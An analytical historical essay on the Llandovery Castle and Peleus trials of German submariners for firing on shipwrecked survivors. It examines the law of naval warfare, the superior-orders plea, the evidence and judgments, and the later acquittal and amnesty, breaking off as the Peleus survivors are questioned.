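# The Llandovery Castle and Peleus trials and the killing of shipwrecked survivors

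## The law on shipwrecked enemies and on obedience before 1945

The Llandovery Castle trial of 1921 and the Peleus trial of 1945 were prosecutions of German submariners for firing on survivors of ships they had sunk. In June 1918 the submarine U-86 torpedoed the British hospital ship Llandovery Castle, and its officers then fired on the lifeboats. The Reichsgericht, the German Supreme Court in Leipzig, convicted two of those officers in July 1921. In March 1944 the submarine U-852 sank the Greek steamer Peleus in the Atlantic, and in October 1945 a British military court in Hamburg convicted the commander, Heinz Eck, and four of his men of killing survivors. Most of the convicted men had obeyed an order, and both courts held that they should have known it was unlawful. Whether that was fair depends on the law at the time on shipwrecked enemies and on a sailor's duty to obey.

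In law, people are *shipwrecked* when they are in peril at sea after losing their ship and commit no hostile act; no one may attack them. They are among those considered *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", whether through wounds, shipwreck, surrender or capture. *Superior orders* is the plea that the accused is not guilty because he obeyed a commander. *Operational necessity* is the plea that an otherwise forbidden act was needed to save the boat or complete its mission. An order is *manifestly unlawful* when its illegality is plain to an ordinary person without legal advice, so that obeying it is no excuse. The Reichsgericht described such an order as one "universally known to everybody, including the accused", to be against the law. An American tribunal later quoted this wording in a judgment reproduced by the online archive PHDN.

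### The treaties and the custom behind them

The main treaty was the tenth Hague Convention of 1907, which adapted the Geneva rules on the wounded to war at sea. Its text, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, sets out detailed rules for hospital ships. If a state built or assigned a ship solely to help the wounded, sick and shipwrecked, and gave the enemy its name, the enemy had to respect the ship and could not capture it. The hull had to be white with a green band, and the ship's boats had to be painted similarly. A commander who suspected a trick did not need to torpedo the ship, because article 4 let him search it, order it off or even detain it. Under article 8, the ship lost its protection if it was used to injure the enemy, but not merely because it carried a wireless set or arms for keeping order on board.

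The convention covers the shipwrecked themselves in much less detail. Article 16 required both sides, after every engagement and "so far as military interests permit", to take steps to look for them and to protect them against pillage and ill-treatment. No article explicitly forbids shooting at survivors in the water. The phrase about military interests limits how much a navy must do for survivors, but it is hard to read as permission to ill-treat them.

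The convention probably did not apply to either case by its own terms. Under article 18 it applied only between contracting powers, and only if every belligerent was a party. Germany ratified it in November 1909. Britain and Greece signed but never ratified it, according to *Convention for the adaptation to maritime warfare* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Article 25 kept the 1899 convention in force between its signatories where they had not ratified the new one, and that earlier text, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, also begins with hospital ships. The problem seems not to have troubled German lawyers in 1921. According to a newspaper report of another Leipzig hospital-ship trial, kept in New Zealand's archive Papers Past, the convention bound the two peoples "although Britain had not ratified it".

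In ruling on the killing of survivors, the Reichsgericht cited article 23 of the Hague regulations on land warfare, which forbids killing unarmed enemies. It reasoned that the same rule must hold at sea for shipwrecked people who have taken refuge in lifeboats. The Peleus prosecutor based his case on this passage, which appears in the official account of that trial in *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1947), published by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the Allied body that collected such cases. The judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the Hamburg court, called the ban on killing unarmed enemies a fundamental usage of war, the product of many centuries' experience. The charge against Eck and his men named no treaty and alleged a killing "in violation of the laws and usages of war". Because the rule rests on custom, the missing ratifications do not weaken it.

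By 1944 Germany had also accepted a rule on submarine warfare. A Washington treaty of 1922 was the first attempt at such a rule. It would have treated submarine commanders as pirates in certain cases, but it never took effect. Its signatories tried again in article 22 of the London naval treaty of 1930, according to *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database, and a protocol of November 1936 repeated that article word for word. Under the text on lagen.nu, submarines had to follow the same rules as surface ships. No warship could sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in "a place of safety", unless the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. The ship's own boats counted as such a place only if the weather, the nearness of land or the presence of another vessel made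 them safe. The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* records that Germany joined on 23 November 1936 and Greece on 11 January 1937. Germany had already accepted the rule in principle. According to Hansard (1935), the First Lord of the Admiralty told the House of Commons that Germany had agreed never again to resort to unrestricted submarine warfare.

The protocol governs the sinking of a ship, but the prosecutor in the Peleus trial made clear at the outset that he did not accuse Eck's crew of sinking the Peleus unlawfully. He accused them of what they did afterwards, with machine guns and grenades. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg did find Karl Dönitz, who had led the U-boat arm, guilty of violating the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on that breach. Its reasons, in the judgment reproduced by PHDN, were a British order of 1940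 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, and Admiral Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

### Why submarines strained the rules

The London rule held submarines to the law for surface ships, but submarines lacked the room that surface warships usually had for a captured crew. At the Washington conference, opponents of submarines argued that a submarine could not take even women and children off a sinking ship. The Peleus, an ordinary steamer, had a crew of 35. A submarine commander who strictly obeyed the "place of safety" rule would often have had to let the merchant ship go.

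Staying on the surface was also dangerous. In the First World War the British used "panic parties", men who pretended to abandon a decoy ship so that a U-boat would come close enough for the ship to attack it, and German officers learned to distrust lifeboats. In the Second World War the main threat came from aircraft. Eck told the Hamburg court about an episode he had heard about before he sailed. A U-boat showing a red cross had taken many survivors on board, and one of them, an airman, signalled to an aircraft not to attack. The aircraft left, then came back and attacked, and the crew had to put the survivors off in order to dive. Eck knew the affair as "Hartenstein", after the boat's commander; it is now better known as the Laconia incident of September 1942. An English witness from the Admiralty confirmed the main points.

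U-boat Command responded by forbidding crews to make any attempt to rescue people from sunken ships. Crews were not to pick up survivors, right their capsized boats or give them food and water, except where a survivor's statements would be important to the U-boat. The order ended with the instruction "Be harsh" and a reminder of the bombing of German cities.

The order was brutal, but on its face it told crews to leave people, not to shoot them. In the *Trial of Karl-Heinz Moehle*, an officer who had passed such orders on to U-boat commanders, defence counsel relied entirely on that difference, arguing that the orders prohibited saving crews but did not direct anyone to kill them. The judge advocate asked him whether sending a lifeboat away at sea did not come to the same thing. The rule was much clearer for Eck's crew. Captain Schnee of U-boat Command, a defence witness, testified that German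 crews had been under orders since the outbreak of war not to kill survivors.

### Two rules on obedience

Section 47 of the Military Penal Code applied to German soldiers and sailors in both 1918 and 1944, and defence counsel read it to the Hamburg court. Under this section, if carrying out an order in the course of duty broke a criminal law, the superior who gave the order was alone responsible. The exception relevant here was that the subordinate was punishable as a participant if he knew that the order concerned an act with a criminal purpose.

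The test was therefore what the sailor knew. Carelessness was not enough to convict him, and he went free if he honestly believed his orders were lawful, even if he was wrong. The Reichsgericht reached opposite verdicts under the section within six weeks. In June 1921 it acquitted Karl Neumann, a U-boat commander who had sunk the hospital ship Dover Castle on superior orders. In July it convicted the two officers of U-86, concluding that the wrong was so obvious that they must have known.

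The British rule was for a long time more lenient to subordinates than the German one. Until April 1944, paragraph 443 of the *Manual of Military Law*, in the chapter on the laws of war, provided that men who broke the recognised rules of warfare on the orders of their government or commander "are not war criminals and cannot therefore be punished by the enemy". The enemy could punish those who had given the orders, if it captured them. The paragraph made no exception for a man who knew he was committing a crime.

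That statement came from the fifth edition of Oppenheim's *International Law*, a standard treatise, and most writers doubted it. Hersch Lauterpacht dropped it when he edited the sixth edition. In April 1944 the War Office replaced the paragraph. Under the new text, an order does not stop an act from being a war crime, nor does it "in principle" protect the man who carries it out. A court must bear in mind that every serviceman has a duty to obey orders "not obviously unlawful", and that he cannot be expected to weigh an order's legal merits scrupulously in war. But he is bound to obey only lawful orders, so he remains liable if he obeys an order to do something that breaks an undisputed rule of warfare and also offends "the general sentiment of humanity".

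Both conditions had to hold, so an act that broke a technical or disputed rule would not meet the standard, nor would one that was shocking but arguably legal. The test in the amended paragraph 443 also depended mainly on the character of the act, which a court can judge without a confession, rather than on one man's state of mind, as in section 47.

Eck's men carried out the shooting on the night of 13 to 14 March 1944, when, under Britain's own manual, an enemy still could not punish men who acted under orders. The amendment appeared only in the Army Orders for April. Counsel in Hamburg argued that the court was not bound by a change which the War Office had simply published. The United Nations War Crimes Commission replied, in its notes on the case, that the manual had never been a source of law. It only set out the law, and a court could accept or reject any statement in it on its merits.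 In the Commission's view, the old paragraph had been a mistake and the amendment corrected it.

This answer was less unfair to the accused than it looks, though it is convenient for the side that wrote the manual, and a reader may feel that a government should be held to its own published view of the law. No German sailor was relying on a British handbook, and his own code had made him punishable throughout if he knew that an order was criminal. When the judge advocate asked defence counsel whether he disputed the principle that servicemen must obey lawful orders only, counsel said that he was not prepared to challenge it.

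### How the two courts came to sit

Under articles 228 and 229 of the Treaty of Versailles, the Allies planned to have as many as 900 Germans handed over for trial in their own courts, as Gerd Hankel recounts in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The German government warned that the arrests might bring it down and offered to prosecute the men before its own highest court. Parliament had already passed a law for this purpose in December 1919. The Allies gave way, and in May 1920 they presented a list of only 45 names, which they described as a test of German good faith.

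*When Justice Is Left to the Losers* (Neuner 2014) counts twelve trials of seventeen men between January 1921 and July 1922, with only ten convictions and no sentence above five years. The two officers of U-86 were not on the British list. Britain had asked for their commander, Helmut Patzig, but the German authorities could not find him and arrested the two officers on their own initiative. German law did not allow criminal trials in absentia, so the Reichsgericht never tried Patzig. Its written judgment on the two officers gives reasons, so its thinking on the law is fairly easy to follow.

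After the Second World War the Allies conducted such trials themselves. For the British trials, a Royal Warrant of 14 June 1945 allowed army commanders to convene military courts to try violations of the laws and usages of war. Each court consisted of a president and at least two other serving officers. If the accused came from an enemy navy, the convening officer had to appoint a naval officer if one was available, and he could add officers from Allied forces. A British brigadier presided over the Peleus trial, sitting with four other British officers, two of them naval, and two Greek naval officers. The rules of evidence were looser than in an ordinary English court, so the prosecution could use written statements from the three survivors, none of whom appeared in person. There was no ordinary appeal, but a convicted man could petition the senior officer who had to confirm the verdict and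 sentence.

None of the seven judges had to be a lawyer. They relied on the judge advocate, Major A. Melford Stevenson, for the law. He advised them and summed up the evidence, but he had no vote and they were free to ignore his advice. The judges gave no reasons for their decision. Lord Wright, the chairman of the United Nations War Crimes Commission, conceded in his foreword to the reports that the lack of a reasoned judgment caused "a certain difficulty", and suggested that in British cases the judge advocate's address helps to explain the result.

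Stevenson's address is good evidence of what the seven officers heard before they withdrew, but only indirect evidence of what persuaded them. He put several of his most important points as questions, asking the officers whether they thought a commander intent on saving his boat would have behaved as Eck did. The record contains no answer to these questions apart from the officers' finding that all five men were guilty.

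## The Llandovery Castle: the sinking, the 1921 judgment and its reversal

The judges in Leipzig, unlike the officers who later sat in Hamburg, wrote down what they believed had happened and the evidence for it. The British government published the proceedings as Command Paper 1450, according to a note in the American Journal of International Law, *German War Trials* (1922). Claud Mullins, who followed the British cases in the courtroom, quoted long passages of the judgment in his book *The Leipzig Trials* (1921), and the B&C Staff Register, a shipping-history website, reproduces his chapter. The judgment is the best account of the night because the judges heard men from both the lifeboat and the submarine. It has the least detail on what happened on the submarine's deck during the firing, since nobody who had been there would talk about it.

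### The sinking

The Llandovery Castle was a passenger liner of 10,639 tons. It carried troops until 1916, when the British government made it a hospital ship to take sick and wounded Canadians home. The judges were satisfied that it never carried troops or munitions again. It had the markings that the Hague Convention required, and Britain had given the ship's name to the enemy. At the end of June 1918 it was on its way back from Halifax to England without patients. It was carrying 164 crew, 80 officers and men of the Canadian Medical Corps and 14 nurses. Of these 258 people, 234 died and 24 survived.

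U-86 torpedoed the ship at about 9:30 p.m. on 27 June. The judges put the place about 116 miles south-west of Fastnet, a rock off the southern tip of Ireland; two other accounts on the B&C Staff Register's page give 114 and 118 miles. German naval orders allowed U-boats to sink hospital ships only inside a declared barred zone, and the ship was far outside it. A note to a press cable, *War Criminals*, in Papers Past, puts the distance at nearly 300 miles.

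First Lieutenant Helmut Patzig, aged 27, had commanded U-86 for five months. He had pursued the ship for a long time, and by the time its hospital lights came on at dusk, he knew it was a hospital ship. He believed, partly on official information, that the enemy was using hospital ships to move troops and munitions. He also seems to have expected American airmen on this one, though the judges could not find out why. The historian Thomas Schlemmer describes a general suspicion in the German navy that all foreign ships, including hospital ships, broke the rules. He thinks it no accident that attacks on hospital ships became more frequent in 1918, as Germany's position on the Western Front worsened.

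Ludwig Dithmar, the first officer of the watch, and Popitz, the third, stood with Patzig in the conning tower. Both advised him not to fire, though the court later convicted Dithmar over the shooting at the lifeboats. According to *Leipzig Trials*, a Morning Post report in Papers Past, Popitz told the court that even the German proclamations promised the ship safety in those waters. John Boldt, the second officer of the watch, was working the depth rudder. Patzig hesitated, then fired two torpedoes. One missed, and the other struck the ship amidships on the port side.

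The ship sank in about ten minutes. The explosion wrecked the wireless, so nobody sent a distress call. The ship carried nineteen lifeboats, most of which could hold 52 people, but the torpedo destroyed some on the port side and others capsized. The judges concluded that five boats got away from the ship and that three were still afloat with people in them after it went down. These were the captain's boat, a small cutter carrying the first officer and five or six seamen, and boat No. 3.

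Those findings limit how many people the gunfire can have killed. The cutter could take 23 people and No. 3 could take 52, so the two boats that later vanished held at most 75, and probably fewer. The torpedo, the sinking and the sea killed the rest of the 234. The nurses had probably died before the shooting began. Sergeant Arthur Knight, who was in a boat with all fourteen of them, reported that the suction of the sinking stern overturned it and that he never saw them again. The court did not find that U-86 shot most of the ship's company, and the charge did not require it to. Popular accounts often make that claim by treating the sinking and the shooting as one event.

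### The questioning, the firing and the cover-up

U-86 surfaced, and Patzig looked for proof that the ship had been a legitimate target. The men in the captain's boat were still pulling swimmers out of the water when he ordered them alongside. They did not come at once, so the Germans fired a pistol as a warning and threatened to use the big gun. Patzig accused the captain, Edward Sylvester, of having eight American airmen on board. Sylvester replied that he had only his crew and members of the Canadian Medical Corps. The Germans also took on board one of the Medical Corps members in the boat, Major Thomas Lyon. According to Legion Magazine, Lyon broke his foot on the steel deck as he landed, and an English-speaking officer told Lyon that he was an American flight officer. Lyon said that he was a doctor.

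The Germans also asked Sylvester whether he had sent a wireless message, according to a history of the ship's owners that the B&C Staff Register quotes. He said he had not been able to. Any submarine commander on the surface would have wanted to know whether help was coming, though with hindsight the question looks sinister, because a ship that sent no signal could disappear without explanation.

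U-86 moved off, then came back and stopped the same boat again. The Germans took aboard the second officer, Chapman, and the fourth officer, Barton, and told them that such a violent explosion could only have come from munitions. The two men answered that the boilers had blown up. At the trial, the German navy's expert conceded that nobody could tell the two kinds of explosion apart by their sound. Popitz and the chief engineer, Knoche, who took part in the questioning, both confirmed in court that it had produced no evidence against the ship.

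The submarine left again, returned and circled the captain's boat so closely that the men in it thought Patzig was trying to ram them. They hoisted a sail and tried to get away. A little later they saw gunfire. The first two shells passed over their boat, and then the gun turned in another direction. They counted twelve to fourteen shots in all and did not see U-86 again. They sailed for about 36 hours until the British destroyer Lysander found them on the morning of 29 June.

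On board U-86, Patzig had given the order to make ready for diving, and the crew had gone below. He stayed on deck with Dithmar, Boldt and Meissner, an experienced gun-layer whom he had specially ordered to be there. The submarine moved about on the surface while the gun fired and had still not dived when the firing ended.

Patzig then hid what had happened from his own navy. He made no entry in the log, and on the chart he drew a false track a long way from the scene. He called the crew together, told them that he would answer for it to God and his conscience, and made them promise to keep silent. He also made two captured British merchant officers aboard U-86 promise silence until the end of the war. When Britain protested through Spain, the German government denied that the ship had been sunk, because the Admiralty in Berlin knew nothing about it. But the crew talked, and according to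 the Morning Post the story was soon gossip in the wardrooms and naval clubs of the German ports.

### How the judges proved it without Patzig

By the time of the trial Patzig had disappeared. The judges said they did not know where he was, but the Morning Post's correspondent wrote that he was living in Danzig and that his address was well known. On 22 July 1921, six days after the verdict, the German cabinet discussed a report of his arrest in Denmark and decided to seek his extradition if the report was true. Newspapers abroad, including the one that printed *A U-Boat Outrage* (in Papers Past), also carried the report, but it came to nothing. The historian Ulrich van der Heyden writes in *German War Crimes during the First World War?* that later research has traced Patzig to Riga, where he was hiding under the name Brümmer.

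The trial opened on 12 July 1921. Van der Heyden counts 63 witnesses, four of them survivors of the ship. Lyon, who had travelled from Canada, began by denouncing Patzig's methods as cowardly, which delighted the Vancouver Sun, as quoted in Legion Magazine. The judges found Chapman quiet, clear-headed and reliable, and took their count of the boats mainly from him. They had further evidence for boat No. 3, because the Germans had taken a man out of it for questioning and later put him into the captain's boat, so he survived.

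Dithmar and Boldt would not describe what had happened on deck, saying they were still bound by their promise to Patzig to keep silent. But Boldt did tell the court, in the version given in the Doughboy Foundation's *The Great War Atrocity That Changed War Crimes Prosecutions Forever*, "I obeyed my commander. His orders were law. I am not guilty". According to van der Heyden, the two men also maintained that they had only been scanning the horizon for enemy ships. Under the indictment, keeping watch counted against them because it had protected the submarine while Patzig fired, and so had made the firing possible.

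No witness saw a shell hit a lifeboat, so the judges had to infer what the gun had been aimed at. The men in the captain's boat had seen the gun flash and the shell burst almost together, which meant that the target was very close. There was no enemy warship nearby. Popitz, lying in his bunk, assumed the shots were meant for the lifeboats, because there was nothing else to shoot at. Knoche thought so too, and told the court that he had pushed the idea away because he did not want to know. Some days later he told Patzig that he could not have done it himself, and Patzig answered that he could never do it again. The judges thought it inconceivable that the two men had been talking only about the torpedo.

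The judges also saw Patzig's secrecy as evidence that he had shelled the boats. He had sent the crew below, supposedly for a dive, but the submarine did not dive, and he kept only two officers and a gunner on deck. The judges reasoned that he knew his crew believed he had shelled the boats, and that if they were wrong he could have corrected them when he assembled them. Instead, he told them to say nothing. The crew were deeply depressed in the days that followed, and when U-86 struck a mine they took it as a punishment for the night of 27 June.

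The cutter and boat No. 3 were never found. The judges saw no reason why they should not have stayed afloat, since the sea was calm and the captain's boat had come through without trouble. A British sloop and four American destroyers searched the area in good weather until the evening of 1 July. They found one empty lifeboat, and its position and description showed that it was the one from which the Lysander had taken Sylvester and his men.

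The judges also held the accused men's silence against them, the part of their reasoning that a modern reader is most likely to dislike. They argued that a promise to keep quiet about a lawful act would not stop a man from denying a crime he had not committed. They also argued that if the promise had covered only the torpedoing, Patzig would have found some way to release his officers from it once they faced a murder charge. This has some force, but it depends on Patzig having cared more about his subordinates than about himself, and his absence from the court suggests otherwise. The naval expert, Commander Saalwächter, praised the two men for keeping their word.

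Saalwächter offered other explanations. Wreckage shooting up from the sunken ship might have smashed the missing boats, or Patzig might have mistaken the lifeboats for small British warships. Neither theory fits the evidence well. The witnesses had seen the boats rowing about after the ship sank, and a commander who believed he was fighting warships would have had no reason to leave the action out of his log. Defence counsel suggested that Meissner, who had since died, had fired the gun. The presiding judge, Dr Schmidt, told counsel not to imagine he could dispose of the affair by blaming a dead man.

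The defence also raised British conduct. It called witnesses who said they had seen troops on hospital ships, and one who claimed to have watched hundreds of men in uniform board the Llandovery Castle at Tilbury. British army medical staff wore ordinary khaki, so he may well have seen them and mistaken them for troops. The German naval command kept a file of such testimony for the trial, which the Bundesarchiv lists as *Unterlagen für die Beweisaufnahme vor dem Reichsgericht im Leipzig im Fall Boldt/Dithmar* (1921). It includes statements about firing on defenceless boats and on people in the water. Schmidt thought all of this irrelevant, and counsel dropped it when he warned that the British would need time to answer it. The chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, had taken the same view. He said that the case concerned only what had happened after the torpedoing, and that even the legality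 of the torpedoing was not before the court.

Later evidence has largely confirmed the finding about the target. In 1926 Patzig gave his lawyer a written statement for the court. According to van der Heyden's summary, he did not deny the shooting but tried to explain why he had ordered his men to fire at the lifeboats. Patzig had the most to lose by this statement, and it is much better evidence than the two officers' silence.

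Van der Heyden's grandfather was the helmsman of U-86. According to van der Heyden, he said in old age, more than forty years after the event, that he had disobeyed orders, opened a porthole in the conning tower and watched. He said he saw Patzig push the gunner aside and take over the gun, and that Patzig had tried to ram the boats. The helmsman never testified, and a family recollection after so long is weak evidence for details. Van der Heyden also wrongly writes that the ramming never came up at the trial. The judges discussed it, said they could not entirely dismiss the suspicion, and left it undecided because Dithmar and Boldt would not have been responsible for it anyway.

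### Why manslaughter, and why four years

The indictment of 11 June 1921 charged Dithmar and Boldt with murder. By the end of the trial Ebermayer was asking only for attempted murder, because he did not think it had been proved that the shells killed anyone. The judges held that people had died, which made the crime more serious than an attempt. But they classed Patzig's crime as manslaughter and convicted the two officers only of helping him.

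The judges concluded that the shelling had killed people in the lifeboats. They thought it very unlikely that the gunners had missed, given the closeness of the target, the two missing boats and the "universally known efficiency" of German U-boat crews. The appeal to efficiency is odd, since the first two shells had gone over the captain's boat. Still, two boats with people in them vanished from a calm sea on the same night that boats were shelled at close range. The judges' conclusion is much more plausible than any other, though Ebermayer's caution was not unreasonable.

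Murder differed from manslaughter in requiring deliberation, so the indictment alleged that Patzig had killed intentionally and "mit Überlegung" (with deliberation). The judges had no doubt that he had intended to kill, but they did not think deliberation had been proved. In their view, Patzig decided to kill the survivors only after the questioning had failed. He had risked everything in the hope of finding troops or munitions, had found nothing, and had to decide quickly how to escape the consequences. The judges reasoned that submarine crews lived under constant strain and that he might have acted in a moment of excitement without weighing what he was doing. They had never seen him and could not judge his character, so they gave him the benefit of the doubt. Dithmar and Boldt benefited too, because they could hardly be guilty of assisting a worse crime than the one he had committed.

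The weakest part of the judgment is its finding that Patzig decided suddenly. The judges themselves had found that he acted to stop news of the sinking from reaching England, and suggested that he may have considered the diplomatic damage to Germany and the risk of bringing neutral states into the war. He also sent his crew below on a pretext and kept his best gunner on deck, which points to a fair amount of deliberation. Mullins noticed another difficulty. Lyon testified that as he was leaving the submarine a German officer took him aside and told him to clear off at once, and Sylvester had said in the lifeboat that he had received a similar hint. Mullins was sure that this officer was Dithmar. If so, Dithmar already knew or guessed what was coming during the questioning, and Patzig's decision cannot have been as sudden as the judges supposed.

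The same incident makes Dithmar a more sympathetic figure. He had argued against firing the torpedo, and he may have tried to save the men in the captain's boat. Mullins thought Dithmar could have reduced his share of the blame by giving evidence. He and Boldt received the same sentence.

Ebermayer wanted the court to treat all three officers as joint perpetrators, in which case it would not matter who had fired the gun. The judges declined, finding no proof that Dithmar and Boldt shared Patzig's purpose or had killed anyone themselves. The decision had been Patzig's, and they had knowingly helped him carry it out, which made them accessories. Schmidt seems to have gone further in court. According to *4 Years for Sinking a Hospital Ship* (1921), an Associated Press report in The New York Times, he announced that both men took part in the firing and shared Patzig's responsibility. The crew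 had noticed that Boldt hurt his hand that night, and thought he had done it helping with the gun. But the written judgment, which is the better guide to what the court decided, does not find that either man fired.

The judges held that Patzig's order did not excuse Dithmar and Boldt, because they had known perfectly well that it was criminal. But the judges reduced the sentence because the main guilt was Patzig's, refusing a commander on board a submarine would have taken unusual resolve, and the two men could not shake off their habit of obedience. They weighed this against the gravity of killing defenceless shipwrecked people and the harm to the German fleet's reputation, and sentenced each man to four years' imprisonment. Ebermayer had asked for four years with hard labour. The judges also dismissed Dithmar from the navy and took away Boldt's right to wear an officer's uniform. They refused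 to deduct the time already spent in custody because of how the two had behaved at the trial.

Sir Ernest Pollock, the British law officer who attended the trials, thought the Leipzig sentences far too light by British standards, though he added that prison carried a special disgrace for a German officer. A Spectator reviewer, writing in *The Leipzig Trials*, was struck that the convicted men went to gaol as ordinary criminals and not to a fortress as heroes. The leniency is easier to see beside the court's longest sentence in the war crimes trials, the five years it gave in January 1921 to a soldier named Lottmann, who had robbed a Belgian innkeeper with two comrades.

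### The escapes, the secret acquittal and the amnesty

Boldt escaped from a Hamburg jail on 17 November 1921, after four months. Dithmar escaped from the prison at Naumburg on 29 January 1922, after a little over six months. Hankel writes in 1914-1918-online that they spent only a few weeks in jail, which does not fit these dates. A cable from Berlin in Papers Past's *War Criminals* attributes both escapes to the same group of former U-boat officers. They bribed Dithmar's warder, and Dithmar climbed the prison wall and jumped into a waiting car. Van der Heyden writes that several of his rescuers later belonged to the group that murdered the German foreign minister, Walther Rathenau. The government offered a reward for Dithmar, but he got away to Barcelona, where he worked in a bank. Boldt started an electrical business in Cali, Colombia.

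In 1925 the German authorities refused a request to pardon the two men because they feared the reaction abroad. In March 1926 President Hindenburg told the justice minister, Wilhelm Marx, that he would consider a pardon if the men gave themselves up. Neuner reports from the ministry's correspondence that Marx would not countersign it. On 5 and 10 July 1926 the men's lawyers applied to have the case reopened. The Reichsgericht's Fifth Senate, a different division from the Second Senate that had convicted them, agreed without giving reasons and suspended the rest of their sentences. On 19 July the Fifth Senate lifted the arrest warrant against Patzig, explaining in two sentences that no urgent suspicion against him remained.

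Patzig's written statement seems to have prompted all this. Van der Heyden's text dates it to 26 July 1926, a week after the warrant was lifted, but the archive reference in his notes gives 6 May. Only the earlier date fits the order of events. Patzig wrote that he had meant to sink a troop carrier, and that the lifeboats were full of soldiers who would have gone back to the enemy's ranks. One of the defence counsel had argued much the same in 1921. Patzig added that in a similar conflict he would have to act in a similar way again. It is very hard to see how a court could read this and conclude that he was no longer seriously suspected of ordering the shooting.

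On 4 May 1928 the Fifth Senate, sitting in closed session, quashed the convictions and acquitted both men. They also received compensation for their time in detention. Van der Heyden says they were acquitted because Patzig had now taken sole responsibility.

Patzig's own case stayed open longer. Officials tried several times to end it, but the German Foreign Office resisted because it expected protests, above all from Britain. In October 1930 parliament widened a 1928 amnesty law to cover politically motivated killings, and on 20 March 1931 the Reichsgericht's Fourth Senate used the new provision to end the proceedings.

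Patzig joined the Nazi Party in November 1933, returned to the navy and resumed his old name in the form Brümmer-Patzig. In 1941 he commanded a captured Dutch submarine. From April 1943 until April 1945 he led the 26th U-boat Flotilla, a training unit, so he was helping to train U-boat crews when Eck's men fired on the wreckage of the Peleus in March 1944. He died in 1984.

### What is left of the judgment

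Under German law, Dithmar and Boldt are not guilty. Accounts that cite the case as a conviction should add that the same court later annulled it, but many leave this out. The judges made findings about Patzig only to decide whether Dithmar and Boldt had assisted a crime, so the findings were not a verdict on him, and he had no chance to contest them. Neuner writes that the Fourth Senate dismissed those findings by ending the case in 1931, but that seems too strong. An amnesty stops a prosecution without deciding whether the accused did what the prosecutor alleged, and the Fourth Senate had to treat the deaths as political killings to apply this one.

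The 1928 acquittal is a more serious challenge to the reasoning of 1921, but from what is known of it, it does little damage. The Second Senate had already held that Patzig gave the order and bore the main guilt. Under Section 47, a subordinate's guilt depended on what he himself knew, so a commander does not clear his men by taking the blame. Patzig would have had to show that they did not know what the gun was firing at, or that they did nothing to help with the firing. His statement, as van der Heyden describes it, addressed neither point, and it confirmed a fact that the judges of 1921 had had to infer.

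Courts outside Germany were never bound by the 1921 judgment and could rely on it only as far as its reasoning persuaded them, so it mattered a good deal how the two decisions were published. The judgment was in print in English within months, but the acquittal came from a closed session, and lawyers abroad had no comparable text of it. The Hamburg prosecutor could still build on the case seventeen years after the acquittal, and the notes on the Peleus trial in the first volume of the *Law Reports* give the case its own heading under the plea of superior orders.

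After 1928, a prosecutor facing German sailors could no longer say without qualification that their own highest court had convicted men for the same act, because the convictions had been reversed. Dithmar and Boldt had gone free with compensation, and the navy had taken their commander back. But the rule against killing shipwrecked people did not depend on what happened to these two officers. Even Saalwächter, who tried to help them, admitted to the court in 1921 that nothing justified firing on helpless men adrift at sea.

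## The Peleus: the killing of the survivors and the 1945 trial

Heinz Eck, the commander, stood trial in Hamburg from 17 to 20 October 1945 and admitted that he had given the order to fire. The judges in Leipzig had had to infer Patzig's order from gun flashes, missing boats and the silence of his officers. Eck said that he had wanted to destroy every trace of the Peleus and that no superior had told him to. The Hamburg court still had to decide what he and his men had been shooting at and what they had known about the people in the water.

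*Trial of Heinz Eck, August Hoffmann, Walter Weisspfennig, Hans Richard Lenz* (Cameron, 1948) contains the full transcript. The United Nations War Crimes Commission condensed the evidence into a few pages, mostly in reported speech, so the wording is not always the witnesses' own.

### Eck and his boat

Eck was 27 when he sank the Peleus, the same age as Patzig in 1918. He had joined the navy in 1934 and served in minesweepers until the summer of 1942, according to IBCC Digital Archive's *German submarine U852*. He then trained for submarines and in June 1943 took command of the newly built U-852, which made only one patrol.

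The boat left Kiel in mid-January 1944 for the Indian Ocean. Before it sailed, Captain Schnee of U-boat Command briefed Eck on the route through the Atlantic, as Schnee later told the court. In the preceding months the navy had lost all the boats of this type in the zone Eck had to cross. These boats were the largest in the German fleet, and therefore the heaviest, slowest and most vulnerable. Allied aircraft, working with aircraft carriers, covered the sea between Freetown, in Sierra Leone, and Ascension Island, and could follow a submarine they had detected there until they destroyed it. Schnee also told the court that the traces of a sunken ship stayed visible from the air for several days.

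*Live Men Do Tell Tales* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1952), a retelling of the trial evidence, puts the recent losses at four boats, all under experienced commanders. By March, U-852 was spending 14 to 16 hours a day under water. The article also attributes a morbid craving for revenge to Eck, but it cites no evidence, and his counsel expressly denied that he had acted from revenge.

### The night of 13 to 14 March

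At dusk on 13 March Eck saw a steamer about 2,000 yards away through the periscope. He was a little south of the equator, in the waters Schnee had warned him about. He surfaced, followed the ship in the dark and fired two torpedoes from about 500 yards. The Peleus broke in two and sank almost at once.

The Peleus was a Greek ship chartered to the British Ministry of War Transport, sailing without cargo from Freetown to the River Plate. The crew consisted of 18 Greeks, eight British seamen, three Chinese, two Egyptians, and one man each from Aden, Russia, Chile and Poland. The first officer, Antonios Liossis, saw the torpedo tracks from the bridge and ordered the helmsman to turn, but it was too late. He next remembered clinging to a hatch cover. He and another Greek reached a raft with a Russian on it, and the three rowed it to a second raft with three men aboard and tied the two together.

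Nobody knows how many of the crew were still alive at this point. The prosecutor, Colonel Halse, told the court that apparently the majority had reached the rafts and floating wreckage, which would mean at least 18. Bennett (2011), in *The 1942 Laconia Order*, says possibly 15, based on a newspaper report from the time of the trial. Since three men were rescued, the attack on the survivors probably caused about a dozen deaths, or more if Halse was right. The torpedoes killed the rest, so it is wrong, as with the Llandovery Castle, to count all the dead as victims of the shooting.

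Eck could see small lights on the water and hear shouting and whistles. He steered towards them and had Lenz, the engineer, question the ship's third officer on board the submarine. Lenz asked about the ship, its voyage, convoy routes, the number of ships at Freetown and whether aircraft escorted the convoys. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he then took the man's life belt, told him to jump back to his raft and assured him that help would come the next day. Bennett writes that the Germans questioned two men. The Commission mentions only one in its account of the prosecutor's opening, but later refers to Lenz writing down "the survivors' statements", so Bennett may be right.

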